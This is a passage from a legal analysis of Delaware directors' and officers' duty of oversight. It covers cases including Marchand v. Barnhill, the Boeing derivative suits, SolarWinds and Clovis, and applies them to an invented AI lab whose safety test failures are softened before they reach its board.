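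In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) used these minutes and the complaint to compare what managers knew with what directors heard. The table gives the main events. At this stage, the court had to assume that the shareholder's specific allegations were true.

| Date | What managers knew | What the board minutes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | Inspectors repeatedly find problems such as dripping condensation. Five tests for listeria are positive in 2013. | No discussion of listeria |
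| January 2014 | An outside laboratory twice reports positive results from the Oklahoma plant. | Nothing about them on 29 January, five days after the second report |
| April 2014 | More listeria tests are positive. Three tests for other bacteria are far above legal limits. | Plant operations "discussed briefly", and a good report from a Texas environmental regulator |
| September 2014 | Positive tests continue, reaching ten for the year. | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
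| 13–21 February 2015 | Texas health officials find listeria in Blue Bell samples, and so does the company at its Texas plant. | No mention of listeria on 19 February |
| 23–25 February 2015 | The company starts a limited recall. | The first discussion of the problem, on 25 February |

The directors left the response to managers. On 25 March, after a second recall, they passed a resolution expressing support for Kruse and his staff. Blue Bell recalled all its products on 20 April.

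The Court of Chancery had dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside testing and regular inspections, and its managers often briefed the board on operations. The trial judge thought the shareholder was really complaining that this system had worked badly, which is not enough for liability under Caremark.

The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because none of this was a system for informing the board. Strine wrote that the duty would be "a chimera" if mentioning operations at a board meeting were enough, since managers at any company will do that. Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no rule that managers must report on it and no set time of year for the directors to discuss it. The directors had heard some of the good news about safety, but they hadn't heard any of the bad news.

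Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for a company whose only real product was ice cream. The directors must have understood that unsafe food could ruin the company, so if they had made no effort to hear about it, the court could infer that they were consciously neglecting their duty, which is bad faith. That inference is plausible but not certain, because directors of a family-run company might have sincerely believed that Kruse had food safety under control, which would be carelessness. The court decided only that the shareholder could try to prove the claim, and the parties settled for $60 million in 2020.

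### The first Boeing case

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The plane's large engines tended to tilt its nose up, and software called MCAS pushed the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor of a kind that often failed, and in both crashes it forced the plane into a dive because of a false reading.

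Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in the first of two oversight cases, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Zurn (2021) refused to dismiss their main claim. Like Strine, she ruled on allegations and company records, not on evidence tested at trial.

None of the Boeing board's five committees was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk, and never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX while Boeing was developing it. A director who retired in 2011 had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. When the directors approved the plane that August, they asked about engine options, schedules and customers' contracts. Three people who were there said nobody asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design was safe.

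Boeing did have an internal Safety Review Board, but mid-level managers and engineers ran it, and it had no way to report to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a manager at the 737 factory wrote to the head of the programme that his "internal warning bells" were going off and that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane. Other employees complained of dangerous pressure to build the 737 MAX quickly and cheaply. Some of their complaints reached senior managers, but none reached the directors.

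Little of this changed after the first crash. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, waited a week before writing to the directors, and told them that the plane was safe. Meanwhile, the US aviation regulator estimated that without a fix to MCAS there would be a fatal crash every two to three years. The directors' first call about the crash was optional. At their December meeting they spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, and in February they decided to put off any investigation of their own. They first discussed the plane's safety at length in April 2019, after the second crash, and set up a committee on it that month.

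Zurn found that these facts closely matched those at Blue Bell. She treated aircraft safety as mission-critical even though Boeing, unlike Blue Bell, had several lines of business. The board had received occasional reports that mentioned safety, but Muilenburg had decided when to send them and what to put in them. Zurn also allowed a claim that the directors had ignored the first crash, a red flag they could notice without a reporting system.

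She also found more direct evidence of what the directors knew. Five days after the second crash, the director Arthur Collins proposed spending a whole board meeting on quality. He later recalled that every board meeting at Medtronic, a medical device company, began with product safety. Both he and another Boeing director, David Calhoun, had served on that board. Calhoun then falsely told newspapers that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane. Zurn concluded from this that he knew what the board should have done.

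Both men were speaking after the second crash, which makes the evidence less conclusive. Collins may not have seen what was missing until then. But directors who had watched another company put safety first at every meeting would find it hard to argue that the idea had never occurred to them.

The shareholders had obtained more than 44,100 documents. Zurn inferred that if none of them showed that the board had monitored safety, no such document existed. In 2025 Delaware limited shareholders' right to inspect records mostly to formal ones, such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders can still use gaps in the minutes against directors, but emails like Collins's are now harder to get before they sue.

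The directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, and admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety, keep the chair and chief executive roles separate, and appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from employees who did certification work for the regulator. The payment was about 1% of the $22.5 billion that Boeing estimated in 2020 as the cost of the crashes and the grounding.

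### How much effort is enough?

In these cases, the boards had allegedly done almost nothing to hear about their company's most important risk. According to Strine, shareholders tend to lose when they have to admit that the board had a relevant committee, required regular reports on the risk or used outside auditors. A court will not ask whether such a system worked well, even when many people have died.

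General Motors shareholders sued the company's directors over its slow recall of cars with faulty ignition switches. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2015, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2016. GM had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the shareholders argued only that it should have had a better one.

The legal minimum for a board lies somewhere between Boeing's occasional reports and GM's weak system. Zurn warned against treating the structures missing at Blue Bell as a checklist, because directors have wide freedom to design a system that suits their company. But her ruling suggests that a board must get regular reports specifically about a mission-critical risk, and that managers can't be left to decide whether to send them.

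Directors would still be in breach if they set up a committee for show, knowing it would never learn anything useful, because their effort to monitor risk has to be in good faith. This is hard to prove because the records of a committee that meets four times a year and hears only good news look much the same whether its members are cynical or merely trusting.

### The lab with no channel

In the no-channel version of the invented example, nobody set up a way for the test team to report to the board, and the green mark the directors see means only that the launch is on schedule. Suppose the lab is a Delaware company, its charter excuses careless directors, and it loses a lot of money after someone uses the model to hurt people.

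A shareholder who inspected the minutes would find no discussion of dangerous abilities. The directors could reply that the lab had tested the model and that a vice president had reviewed the results. Blue Bell's directors made much the same argument about their manual and audits, and it failed because those measures informed only managers. The green mark would not help much either, since it is even less informative than being told that an audit "went well". The claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss if the court accepted that safety is mission-critical for an AI lab, which is debatable.

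Winning at trial would be harder, because the shareholder would have to prove what each director knew. A director who had served on another lab's safety committee would struggle to explain why she never asked for one at this lab. A director who honestly mistook the green mark for a safety approval would have a better defence. He was careless not to ask what the mark meant, but the charter shields directors from liability for carelessness.

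The directors could also argue that a reporting system would have made no difference. Allen noted that even an adequate system will not prevent every loss, and left open which side must prove that the lack of one caused the loss. If the lab's staff were as reliable as the four people in the earlier calculation, only about 41% of warnings would reach the board intact, so the directors would probably not have received a clear warning even with a reporting system.

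The shareholder would have a much weaker case if, a year earlier, the board had set up a safety committee that received one page from the vice president every quarter. The lab could still release the same model after the same 12 failures, and the same people could get hurt. But the lab would have a reporting system, so the shareholder would have to show that the directors knew the system was useless or had ignored a warning that reached them. The committee would still have some value, because the team lead could send it the 30% figure, and a director who received the figure could no longer say that nobody had told her.

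## Are directors liable for warnings that stopped below them?

Directors are usually not liable for a warning that stopped below them if the company had a working system for reporting to its board. A shareholder can still sue them for ignoring a red flag, which is a warning that reached them and was clear enough that ignoring it implies bad faith. But in August 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed such a claim against Boeing's directors over a plane that lost a panel in flight. The directors had received about three years of reports on manufacturing problems, and the judge found that none was a red flag.

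### Four tests for a red flag

Under Stone v. Ritter, directors who have set up a reporting system are still in breach if they consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders usually try to prove this by pointing to red flags. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, boils the case law down to four tests:

- The warning actually reached the directors.
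- It signalled that the company was breaking the law or heading for serious harm, clearly enough that the need to act was evident.
- The directors consciously ignored it.
- It was closely connected to the harm that followed.

A claim must meet all four requirements. Bad faith here means knowingly ignoring a warning, so the warning must have reached the directors. Even when it did, it is hard to show that they ignored it, because judges presume that directors responded in good faith, and a failed fix does not rebut that presumption.

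### Boeing's reporting system after 2021

The settlement of the first Boeing case, over the two 737 MAX crashes, gave the board much better access to safety information. Boeing set up an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board met at least every two months, and at each meeting it discussed airplane safety and heard from managers on safety and quality in the commercial airplane business. The chief aerospace safety officer gave a separate update twice a year.

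The committee received a register of safety risks, reports on recent incidents and their causes, and papers on topics that needed special attention. It also heard about Speak Up, a confidential channel for employees to report unsafe practices. Boeing aimed to tell directors about serious incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as it reasonably could. A separate audit committee received a yearly report on the risk that Boeing was breaking laws or regulations.

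### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, which is a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The plane landed safely, but seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries.

The fuselage had come from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with faulty rivets. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, took out four bolts and opened the plug to reach the rivets. Nobody on the job that day had opened or closed a door plug before. The workers had the rivets replaced but closed the plug without its bolts. They made no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the work.

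The board's committee met within a day, whereas after the first 737 MAX crash in 2018 the chief executive had waited a week before writing to the directors. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, then audited Boeing and Spirit and identified 97 alleged breaches of its rules. It also limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 planes a month.

### Ninety-five pages of alleged red flags

Three public pension funds sued 25 current and former directors and officers. The funds could not argue that the board lacked a reporting system, so they argued that it had ignored the information it received through that system. They devoted 95 pages of their complaint to reports and presentations that the directors had received over three years, and treated nearly every update on manufacturing risks as a red flag.

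Zurn (2026) dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* on 13 August. She had also ruled on the first Boeing case and had since joined the Delaware Supreme Court. The table lists the main groups of warnings and her reasons for rejecting them.

| What the directors heard | Why it was not a red flag |
|---|---|
| The workforce was new and inexperienced, and suppliers' defects meant extra repairs. | These were ordinary business risks. |
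| The FAA had sent letters of investigation and notices of formal action. | Nothing showed that the directors knew what these were about. |
| Employees were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. | Managers were working on the problem, so the board did not need to step in. |
| Workers left debris in planes, lost track of tools and installed unapproved parts. | Nothing showed that this had contributed to the accident. |

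The FAA's letters and notices may have been the warning closest to the cause of the accident. Boeing has to keep a record when workers remove a part, and nobody had recorded the removal of the four bolts. In a later plea agreement, Boeing and federal prosecutors said that the FAA had taken many formal or informal actions since 2019 over the company's policy on removals. The 2022 and 2023 compliance reports to directors mentioned letters and notices, but the shareholders could not show that the reports gave their subject. Zurn counted the letters and notices among the warnings that nobody had "waved in front of" the defendants.

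A director could have asked what the letters were about. In a footnote, Zurn quoted an older, broader test, under which a warning also counts if it is "visible to the careful observer". She did not discuss whether a careful director would have followed up on the letters. Failing to ask would probably have been carelessness at most, and a charter can excuse carelessness.

In another footnote, Zurn set aside the complaint's several cases of alleged retaliation against whistleblowers because the shareholders did not claim that the board knew about them, or that it had acted in bad faith by failing to set up a system that would have informed it. This follows from the law, but retaliation is also one of the main reasons warnings stop below a board. In December 2023, a month before the accident, the safety committee heard that employees had made fewer Speak Up reports than in 2022. That could mean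 that there were fewer problems or that employees had become more afraid to report them.

The shareholders' argument about false certifications was stronger, because the certifications broke rules and the directors knew about them. Managers had told the audit committee that the rate of false certifications was "steady" from 2021 to 2023 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. But the same reports described new training, better tools and an investigation into the causes, which found that many employees misunderstood the procedures. Zurn concluded that managers were "extremely attentive". Another judge might have asked how many years without improvement should pass before a board has to act itself.

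The shareholders also claimed that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. Zurn found that the evidence suggested otherwise. In a December 2022 presentation, for instance, managers marked staffing, quality and the supply chain as yellow or red risks and postponed the target of 38 planes a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023.

She also worried that accepting the shareholders' argument could turn the amount and detail of Boeing's reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". She quoted the defendants' reply that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and thought the directors had seen yellow flags at most.

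Shareholders normally have 30 days to appeal, and no appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The Delaware Supreme Court may soon hear a case about the internet company Cloudflare, but according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*, it concerns a share restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control. The case would affect oversight cases only if the court said something general about good faith.

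### Business risk and legal risk

Directors can decide how much business risk their company takes, and Delaware judges are reluctant to review those decisions after a loss, when the right choice looks obvious. But directors may not let the company break the law. A shareholder who sues them over a warning is therefore much more likely to succeed if the warning was about lawbreaking than if it was only about danger.

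This distinction mattered in a case about SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, affecting up to 18,000 customers. The company's share price fell by almost 40% after the attack became public in December 2020. Shareholders sued the directors, but Sam Glasscock, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, dismissed their claim in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022).

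The shareholders could not point to any law that SolarWinds had broken. Federal guidance covered what companies should tell investors about cybersecurity, not how they should protect their systems, and SolarWinds was the victim of the crime. Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for a company like SolarWinds. He could imagine an extreme case in which directors were liable for ignoring a business risk, but no Delaware court had held directors liable for that alone. He did not decide whether a court could, because the claim failed anyway.

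Two of the board's committees were responsible for cybersecurity. At a briefing in February 2019, managers told one of them that staff had used the company's incident response process 94 times in the previous year. The committee seems to have planned another discussion for January 2020, but never held it. In the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the attack, neither committee reported to the full board on cybersecurity, and the board never discussed it.

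More specific warnings did not reach even the committees. In 2017 a cybersecurity specialist told managers about weaknesses and later complained in his resignation email that they had not made the changes he wanted. SolarWinds used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019, when an outsider told its IT team about it. The shareholders did not claim that any director had heard about the password, so Glasscock held that the board could not have acted in bad faith over it.

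The judge thought the committees' silence should have concerned a prudent director, but that failing to ask for a report was only careless. The committees had to choose which topics to raise with the board, and the plaintiffs did not identify anything in their complaint that committee members knew and should have passed on. He would have viewed a sham committee differently, or one that failed to investigate serious misconduct after a warning. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision in 2023.

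The line between the two kinds of risk is less clear than these rulings suggest. Boeing's inexperienced workforce was a business risk, but inexperienced workers are also more likely to break rules on record-keeping. Nobody repairing the Alaska Airlines plane had experience with door plugs. Judges also describe the line differently. Under the standard Zurn applied, red flags also include warnings that a company is "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", but in a footnote she quoted another ruling that limits them to obvious and serious "legal violations". Under the narrower wording, a warning that a lawful product was dangerous might never be a red flag.

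### Cases where the warning reached the board

Claims do better when directors have received a specific warning that the company is breaking the law. AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, owned a business that illegally repackaged cancer drugs into syringes. According to Cohen Milstein's *Delaware Court Says Board Must Properly Monitor Mission Critical Compliance Risk*, shareholders alleged that this business "was run like a criminal organization". The warnings included a lawsuit by a former executive and a subpoena from federal prosecutors. In Teamsters v. Chou (2020), Glasscock refused to dismiss the claim that the directors had consciously disregarded such warnings.

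The shareholders still lost. A board can appoint a special litigation committee of one or more independent directors to investigate a claim and decide whether pursuing it would help the company. AmerisourceBergen's committee had a single member, who recommended ending the case. Glasscock agreed in November 2023 (Sidley, *Don't Go It Alone?*, 2024). The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in a short order, *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Cencora, Inc.* (Traynor, 2024).

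In Brewer v. Turner, the warning went straight to the board in November 2019, when a former in-house lawyer at Regions Bank sent the directors a draft lawsuit accusing the bank of charging illegal overdraft fees. The directors hired a law firm, which reported to their audit committee about a month later, but the bank kept charging the fees until July 2021. In 2022 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and return $141 million to customers, according to the National Law Review's *An Expansion of 'Caremark'?* (2025).

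The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the main claim in September 2025. A federal regulator had found that the bank knew the fees were illegal and kept charging them while it looked for other ways to raise the money. The minutes did not help the directors either. They first mentioned the law firm's report in July 2020, without recording what it had found. In December 2025, in *John M. Turner, Jr. v. Katherine Richards Brewer*, Seitz (2025) refused the directors an early appeal without deciding whether they were liable.

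In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden think the Regions and Boeing rulings reflect different attitudes to oversight claims. The Regions court treated a dismissed employee's accusation as a red flag and accepted that several weak warnings could add up to a strong one. In the Boeing case, Zurn sorted the warnings into groups and found a reason to reject each group. But the facts also differed. The Regions directors had allegedly chosen to let the bank keep breaking the law for money, while Boeing's shareholders had no evidence that its directors had made such a choice.

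### Getting past the board

Like the shareholder at Blue Bell, shareholders who sue without first asking the board to do so must show that at least half the directors could not judge the claim impartially, usually because those directors would probably be liable themselves. Lawyers call this "demand futility". The court looks at each director and each claim separately.

Boeing's board had 12 members when the case began, so the shareholders had to disqualify at least six. A warning that reached only a committee would rarely disqualify that many. If four committee members received a clear warning and all ignored it in bad faith, the other eight directors could still decide whether the company should sue.

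The rule also protects officers. The pension funds sued 13 Boeing officers on the same grounds as they sued the directors. Zurn found that the directors could decide impartially whether to sue the officers, so she left that decision to them and dismissed the claim without examining what each officer knew. If the vice president of the invented lab hid the 12 failures from the board, the directors' ignorance would leave them free to have the company sue her, but shareholders could not normally force them to do so.

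Investors can sometimes sue under federal law over what a company told them about safety. In December 2024 a federal judge let such claims proceed against Boeing's directors. Zurn held that these claims did not prevent the directors from judging the Delaware claim impartially, because misleading investors about oversight is different from neglecting it. An appeals court later removed class-action status from a separate suit by Boeing investors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026).

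### When the board's papers are the main evidence

In March 2025, Delaware amended section 220 of its company law to limit shareholders' right to inspect records. The records shareholders can normally see include minutes and the materials directors received in connection with the board's actions. To get more, a shareholder has to show a compelling need and give clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce the closest equivalent.

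The Boeing shareholders had collected their records before suing in February 2025, so the new limits did not cause their loss. But the limits will make it harder to bring claims about warnings that never reached directors. Debevoise advises companies that formal board papers are now especially important. It notes that Boeing's papers helped its directors by recording who was responsible for each problem and what they were doing about it.

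Board papers are good evidence that directors heard nothing about a risk, as the minutes were at Blue Bell, but poor evidence that a report was wrong. In the honest-loss version of the invented example, the directors' file contains a green mark and perhaps the words "acceptable after mitigations". The 12 failures are in the test team's spreadsheet, and the team lead's weaker description is in an email. A shareholder who can see only the directors' file would find regular, reassuring reports to the board, which would help the directors' defence.

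The missing figures might still come out through a criminal investigation, a regulator or a whistleblower. But such evidence often shows only what staff knew. Boeing's shareholders learned from the plea agreement that the FAA had been concerned about removals, but they still could not show that the directors had known.

Even a careful summary can lose the detail that makes a warning relevant. In their memo on the Boeing ruling, Yim and colleagues describe the removal records as records of data removed from public registries, when they are records of parts taken off aircraft. A director who read only the memo would have no reason to connect those records with the missing bolts.

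### The lab with a safety committee

Suppose the invented lab has a safety committee, and the vice president sends it one page every quarter. The last page before the launch includes the green mark and the phrase "acceptable after mitigations". The lab releases the model, people get hurt, and a shareholder sues the directors.

The claim would probably fail at once, because the 12 failures never reached the directors. It would make no difference whether the vice president had hidden the figures or honestly misunderstood them. The shareholder could argue that the word "mitigations" was a warning, since it implied something had needed fixing. But Boeing's directors knew about the FAA's letters, though apparently not what they were about, and that was not enough.

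Now suppose the team lead emails the committee directly that the model failed 30% of the time, above the limit of 20%, and that nobody has tested the new filter. This warning reached the directors and is closely connected to the harm. They might reply that exceeding the limit was a business risk, because the limit was the lab's own rule and exceeding it broke no law. If they also asked the vice president about the email and accepted her answer that the filter had solved the problem, a court would probably find that they had responded in good faith, even if she was wrong.

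The directors would be more likely to be held liable if they had read the email, understood it and told nobody because they wanted the launch to go ahead. They could also be held liable if they had agreed never to look at emails from the test team, because under Stone they cannot rely on ignorance they arranged.

### Should a working system protect directors?

The best argument for protecting directors is that they would otherwise have a reason to ask for less information. If any report could later count as a red flag, a cautious lawyer would advise the board to request fewer reports and keep them vague. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley argue that reports on problems that managers are already fixing may show that the system is working. Their firm represented Boeing and its directors, but the point does not depend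 on who makes it. The old Boeing board had very few safety reports, and shareholders should not find it easier to sue a board because it has asked for more.

It can also be unfair to hold directors personally liable for what others failed to tell them. Boeing has more than 150,000 employees, and its directors could not have known how a few workers had repaired one plane. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, stresses that Delaware law does not expect directors to know everything or never make mistakes. If it did, companies with dangerous products might struggle to recruit capable directors, as Allen suggested in Caremark.

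However, this protection gives directors little reason to check that the reports they receive are accurate. A director who compares a summary with the raw results may find a problem that she then has to act on. If she never looks, she is at worst careless, and the charter will usually excuse her. The four tests are also poorly suited to how companies lose information. Detailed warnings are the most likely to count as red flags, but the detail often disappears on the way up, so what reaches the board may be too general to count.

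Before the ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) described a further argument that directors should face stiffer liability when a company fails again after misconduct and reforms. Zurn did not adopt it. In the directors' favour, the crashes involved faulty software and design, while the door plug failure came from a manufacturing mistake. But employees had complained in 2018 about dangerous pressure in the 737 factory, so the board had some reason to check whether such complaints were now reaching it.

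Zurn's reasoning is convincing where the shareholders could not show that the directors knew something, as with the FAA's letters and the alleged retaliation. It is weaker on the false certifications, which the directors knew about and which had not improved in three years. But treating every report as a possible red flag would punish boards for asking questions and do nothing about boards that never check the answers. Her footnote on retaliation suggests a narrower claim that future shareholders could try. If they could show that the directors knew employees were afraid to use Speak Up and deliberately did nothing about it, they would not need to prove that any particular warning had reached the board.

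## Who is liable when a report to the board was softened or withheld?

An officer who knowingly keeps a warning from the board is more exposed to liability than the directors who never received it. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, while officers must tell the board what it needs to know. But officers owe that duty to the company, so the company, or someone acting in its name, has to sue them. In the clearest recent example, an administrator took over Teligent, a bankrupt drug maker, and sued over emails in which two executives had discussed leaving a critical inspection off the board's slides.

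### When directors can rely on a report

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's company law, directors are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees, committees and outside advisers. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018), directors can rely on an expert only if the expert was chosen with reasonable care and they believe the advice is within the expert's competence. Unlike Australian law, section 141(e) does not require directors to check the report for themselves.

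The invented lab's directors could therefore accept "acceptable after mitigations" from the vice president for safety without asking for the spreadsheet. The section would not protect the chief executive for decisions he made as an officer, though a court would still consider whether he had honestly trusted the vice president.

Directors who know or suspect that a report is false are not relying on it in good faith. They also need a real report to rely on. In the Trans Union case of 1985, the directors approved the company's sale after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. The Delaware Supreme Court held that section 141(e) did not protect them, because he barely knew the terms and they had asked him very little. A green mark that an assistant picked from three colours is also a thin report, even though it is based on the vice president's assessment.

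### The drug trial at Clovis

Directors may also lose the protection if the report itself contains a warning. Clovis Oncology had no products on the market and was developing a lung cancer drug, Roci. Roci's prospects depended on its response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink meaningfully. The trial followed a standard called RECIST, which counts a response only if a later scan confirms it. Clovis also counted unconfirmed responses, which made Roci look about as good as a rival drug, Tagrisso.

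Shareholders sued the directors of Clovis Oncology. Slights (2019) refused to dismiss the oversight claim in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. The table gives the response rates the shareholders alleged.

| Date | What the directors saw | What Clovis told the public |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 58%, which managers expected to improve with patients' second and third scans | 58%, repeated in August |
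| About September 2014 | 63%, next to Tagrisso's confirmed 70%. Another presentation marked Roci's rate "Unconfirmed". | A rate similar to Tagrisso's, then 67% in November |
| December 2014 | A forecast of under 60% by mid-March, and possibly under 50% | The earlier, higher figures again, in the February annual report |
| April 2015 | From 37.1% to 53.3%, depending on the group of patients | 59% in a medical journal the next day |
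| October 2015 | 46%, marked "(Unconf + Conf)" | 60% in early November |

In July 2015 the whole board signed a prospectus that gave the rate as 60%, a week after managers had received a final figure of 42%. That October, Clovis told regulators that the confirmed rate was between 28% and 34%. When Clovis published this in November, its share price fell by 70%, cutting its market value by more than $1 billion.

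Clovis had a working reporting system, and its directors spent hours discussing the trial. Slights thought they should have noticed that managers were counting unconfirmed responses, and wrote that the slides should at least have prompted questions. The board was full of experts, including a Harvard professor who had led many early trials of new treatments, and the company had raised hundreds of millions of dollars partly because of the response rate. Slights also rejected the defence under section 141(e) at this stage, because the slides and the race against Tagrisso gave the directors reasons not to trust managers' figures.

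A director could have roughly corrected the rate herself. According to one report to the board, 80% of unconfirmed responses were later confirmed. If she had assumed that none of the responses in the 63% figure had yet been confirmed, she would have estimated a rate of about 50%, which was well below Tagrisso's but still far above the drug's true rate.

The directors replied that regulators had accepted unconfirmed responses as interim results, and that the shareholders were treating a technical detail as if it were obvious. Slights left both points for trial. He also warned that the shareholders might struggle to show that poor oversight had caused the loss, because the drug might simply not have worked. Another weakness of the ruling is that it relies on what directors "should have understood", which is a test of carelessness, when an oversight claim needs bad faith. Slights connected the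 two by inferring that experts who watched this number so closely did understand it, which is plausible but unproven.

The green mark on the invented lab's slide gives directors much less information than Clovis's slides did. Clovis's slides had a percentage, a competitor's percentage and a warning label, and the directors knew which rule the label referred to. The lab's slide has no failure rate or limit, and it does not mention that nobody has tested the filter, so even an expert could not find the problem from it. The lab's directors would therefore have a better defence than Clovis's. A vice president who removes every sign of doubt from a report misleads the directors but also protects them from liability.

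### Why officers have a duty of oversight

Delaware judges had applied the duty of oversight only to directors until January 2023, when Laster (2023) extended it to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. The defendant, David Fairhurst, had been McDonald's head of human resources. In 2016 and 2018, restaurant workers filed coordinated complaints of sexual harassment with a federal agency and held walkouts or strikes in many cities. Former managers said that human resources ignored complaints. At a staff party in November 2018, Fairhurst pulled an employee onto his lap in front of more than 30 people. Laster inferred from Fairhurst's own harassment of staff that he had also consciously ignored warnings about harassment by others.

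Laster reasoned that boards meet only six to ten times a year and depend on officers for information, so officers must make a good-faith effort to gather it. The Delaware Supreme Court had held in 2009 that officers owe the same duties as directors. Laster added that if officers had no duty of oversight, a board could not sue an officer who made no effort to find out about problems or report them.

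He also relied on a 2005 federal appeals ruling about the airline Tower Air, whose officers had allegedly done nothing when the director of safety told them about maintenance problems. The appeals court thought that only bad faith could explain this. But it was "less sure" that the officers had also done wrong by not telling the directors, so an officer who fixes a danger without telling the board is harder to condemn than one who does nothing about it.

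An officer's duty normally covers only her own area. The chief executive and the chief compliance officer are probably responsible for the whole company, but the head of sales does not have to build its financial reporting system. Officers must deal with red flags in their area or report them upwards. Laster suggested that any officer might have to report a sufficiently prominent red flag, and that no officer may dismiss credible evidence that the company is breaking the law as "not in my area". In the invented lab, the 12 failures are in the vice president's area, so a chief financial officer who came across the spreadsheet could probably leave it to her, unless he had reason to think that the release would be illegal or the danger was glaring.

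An officer, like a director, is liable for poor oversight only if she acted in bad faith. But the company can still sue her for gross negligence, and its charter cannot protect her from that claim.

The law professor Stephen Bainbridge criticised the ruling in a comment for the Washington Legal Foundation (2023). He thought Laster had taken an arguably unprecedented step, and had rewritten the shareholders' complaint to do so, because they had accused Fairhurst of breaching his duty of care. In March, Laster (2023) dismissed the claim against Fairhurst in *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*. He had found no valid claim against the directors, so they could decide impartially whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) wrote that the dismissal raised questions about how much weight the January ruling would carry as a precedent.

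Other judges on the same court have nevertheless followed it. Hanley's *Chancery Court* reports that in January 2026 Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the court, refused to dismiss claims against the directors and an executive officer of the estate agency eXp over its handling of sexual misconduct allegations. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) identifies the officer as the chief executive and notes that oversight suits are rarely based on sexual misconduct.

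### Bad news that is not a red flag

Segway sued its former president, Judy Cai, alleging that she had known about falling sales and rising unpaid bills from customers and had hidden them. After she left, managers at Segway's parent company found more than $5 million in customers' debts that nobody had properly recorded. Segway claimed only that Cai had breached her duty of oversight, not that she had been careless, apparently believing that a breach of oversight was easier to show against an officer than against a director.

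Will (2023), in *Segway Inc. v. Cai*, called Segway's argument a "distressing reading of our law" and dismissed the case. Segway had not alleged that Cai overlooked fraud or other illegality, and ordinary commercial problems are not red flags. Nothing in the complaint suggested bad faith either. In Will's view, a company would at least have to show that the officer had not honestly tried to monitor major compliance risks in her own area that could hurt the company or other people.

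This is a problem for a lab that wants to sue an officer over a hidden test result, because a judge could treat exceeding the lab's own limit as a mere business risk. The lab would do better to sue the officer for failing to pass on information.

### The duty to pass on information

Officers and other employees are agents of their company, meaning that they act on its behalf. Laster quoted the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It requires agents to make a reasonable effort to tell the company any facts they know or should know that the company would want or that matter to their work. This duty covers ordinary bad news as well as lawbreaking. In a 2010 case about the clothing company Hampshire Group, Strine held that officers must report important information about their area to a more senior officer or the board. They are liable if they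 fail to through gross negligence or disloyalty.

Agents can follow reasonable instructions about what to report. In the avoidance version of the invented example, the vice president could argue that the chief executive told her to keep raw numbers out of board papers. But she owes her duty to the company, and he is only another of its agents. He would be more exposed to liability than she would, because he withheld figures from a board he had to keep informed.

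Courts take a stricter view of officers who deceive the board on purpose. In 2009 Strine let claims proceed against two senior officers of the insurer AIG who had allegedly known of fraudulent schemes and hidden them from the independent directors. Both were also directors, so the ruling did not settle what they owed as officers. In 2023, after a trial, McCormick held the chief executive of the software company Mindbody liable for steering its sale towards a buyer he favoured without telling his board.

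McDonald's sued its former chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook, for making false statements to its investigators about his relationships with employees. He returned $105 million, according to the law firm Goodwin (2023).

An adviser can also be liable for misleading a board. In 2014 Laster found that an investment bank, RBC, had misled the directors of the ambulance company Rural/Metro during its sale, and RBC had to pay shareholders about $76 million. He also found that the directors had supervised the bank carelessly, though they had already settled. In *Reliance by Directors*, the corporate lawyer Atkins (2014) cited a footnote in this ruling when he argued that courts apply section 141(e) in a way that does not protect conscientious directors enough.

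### The slide missing at Teligent

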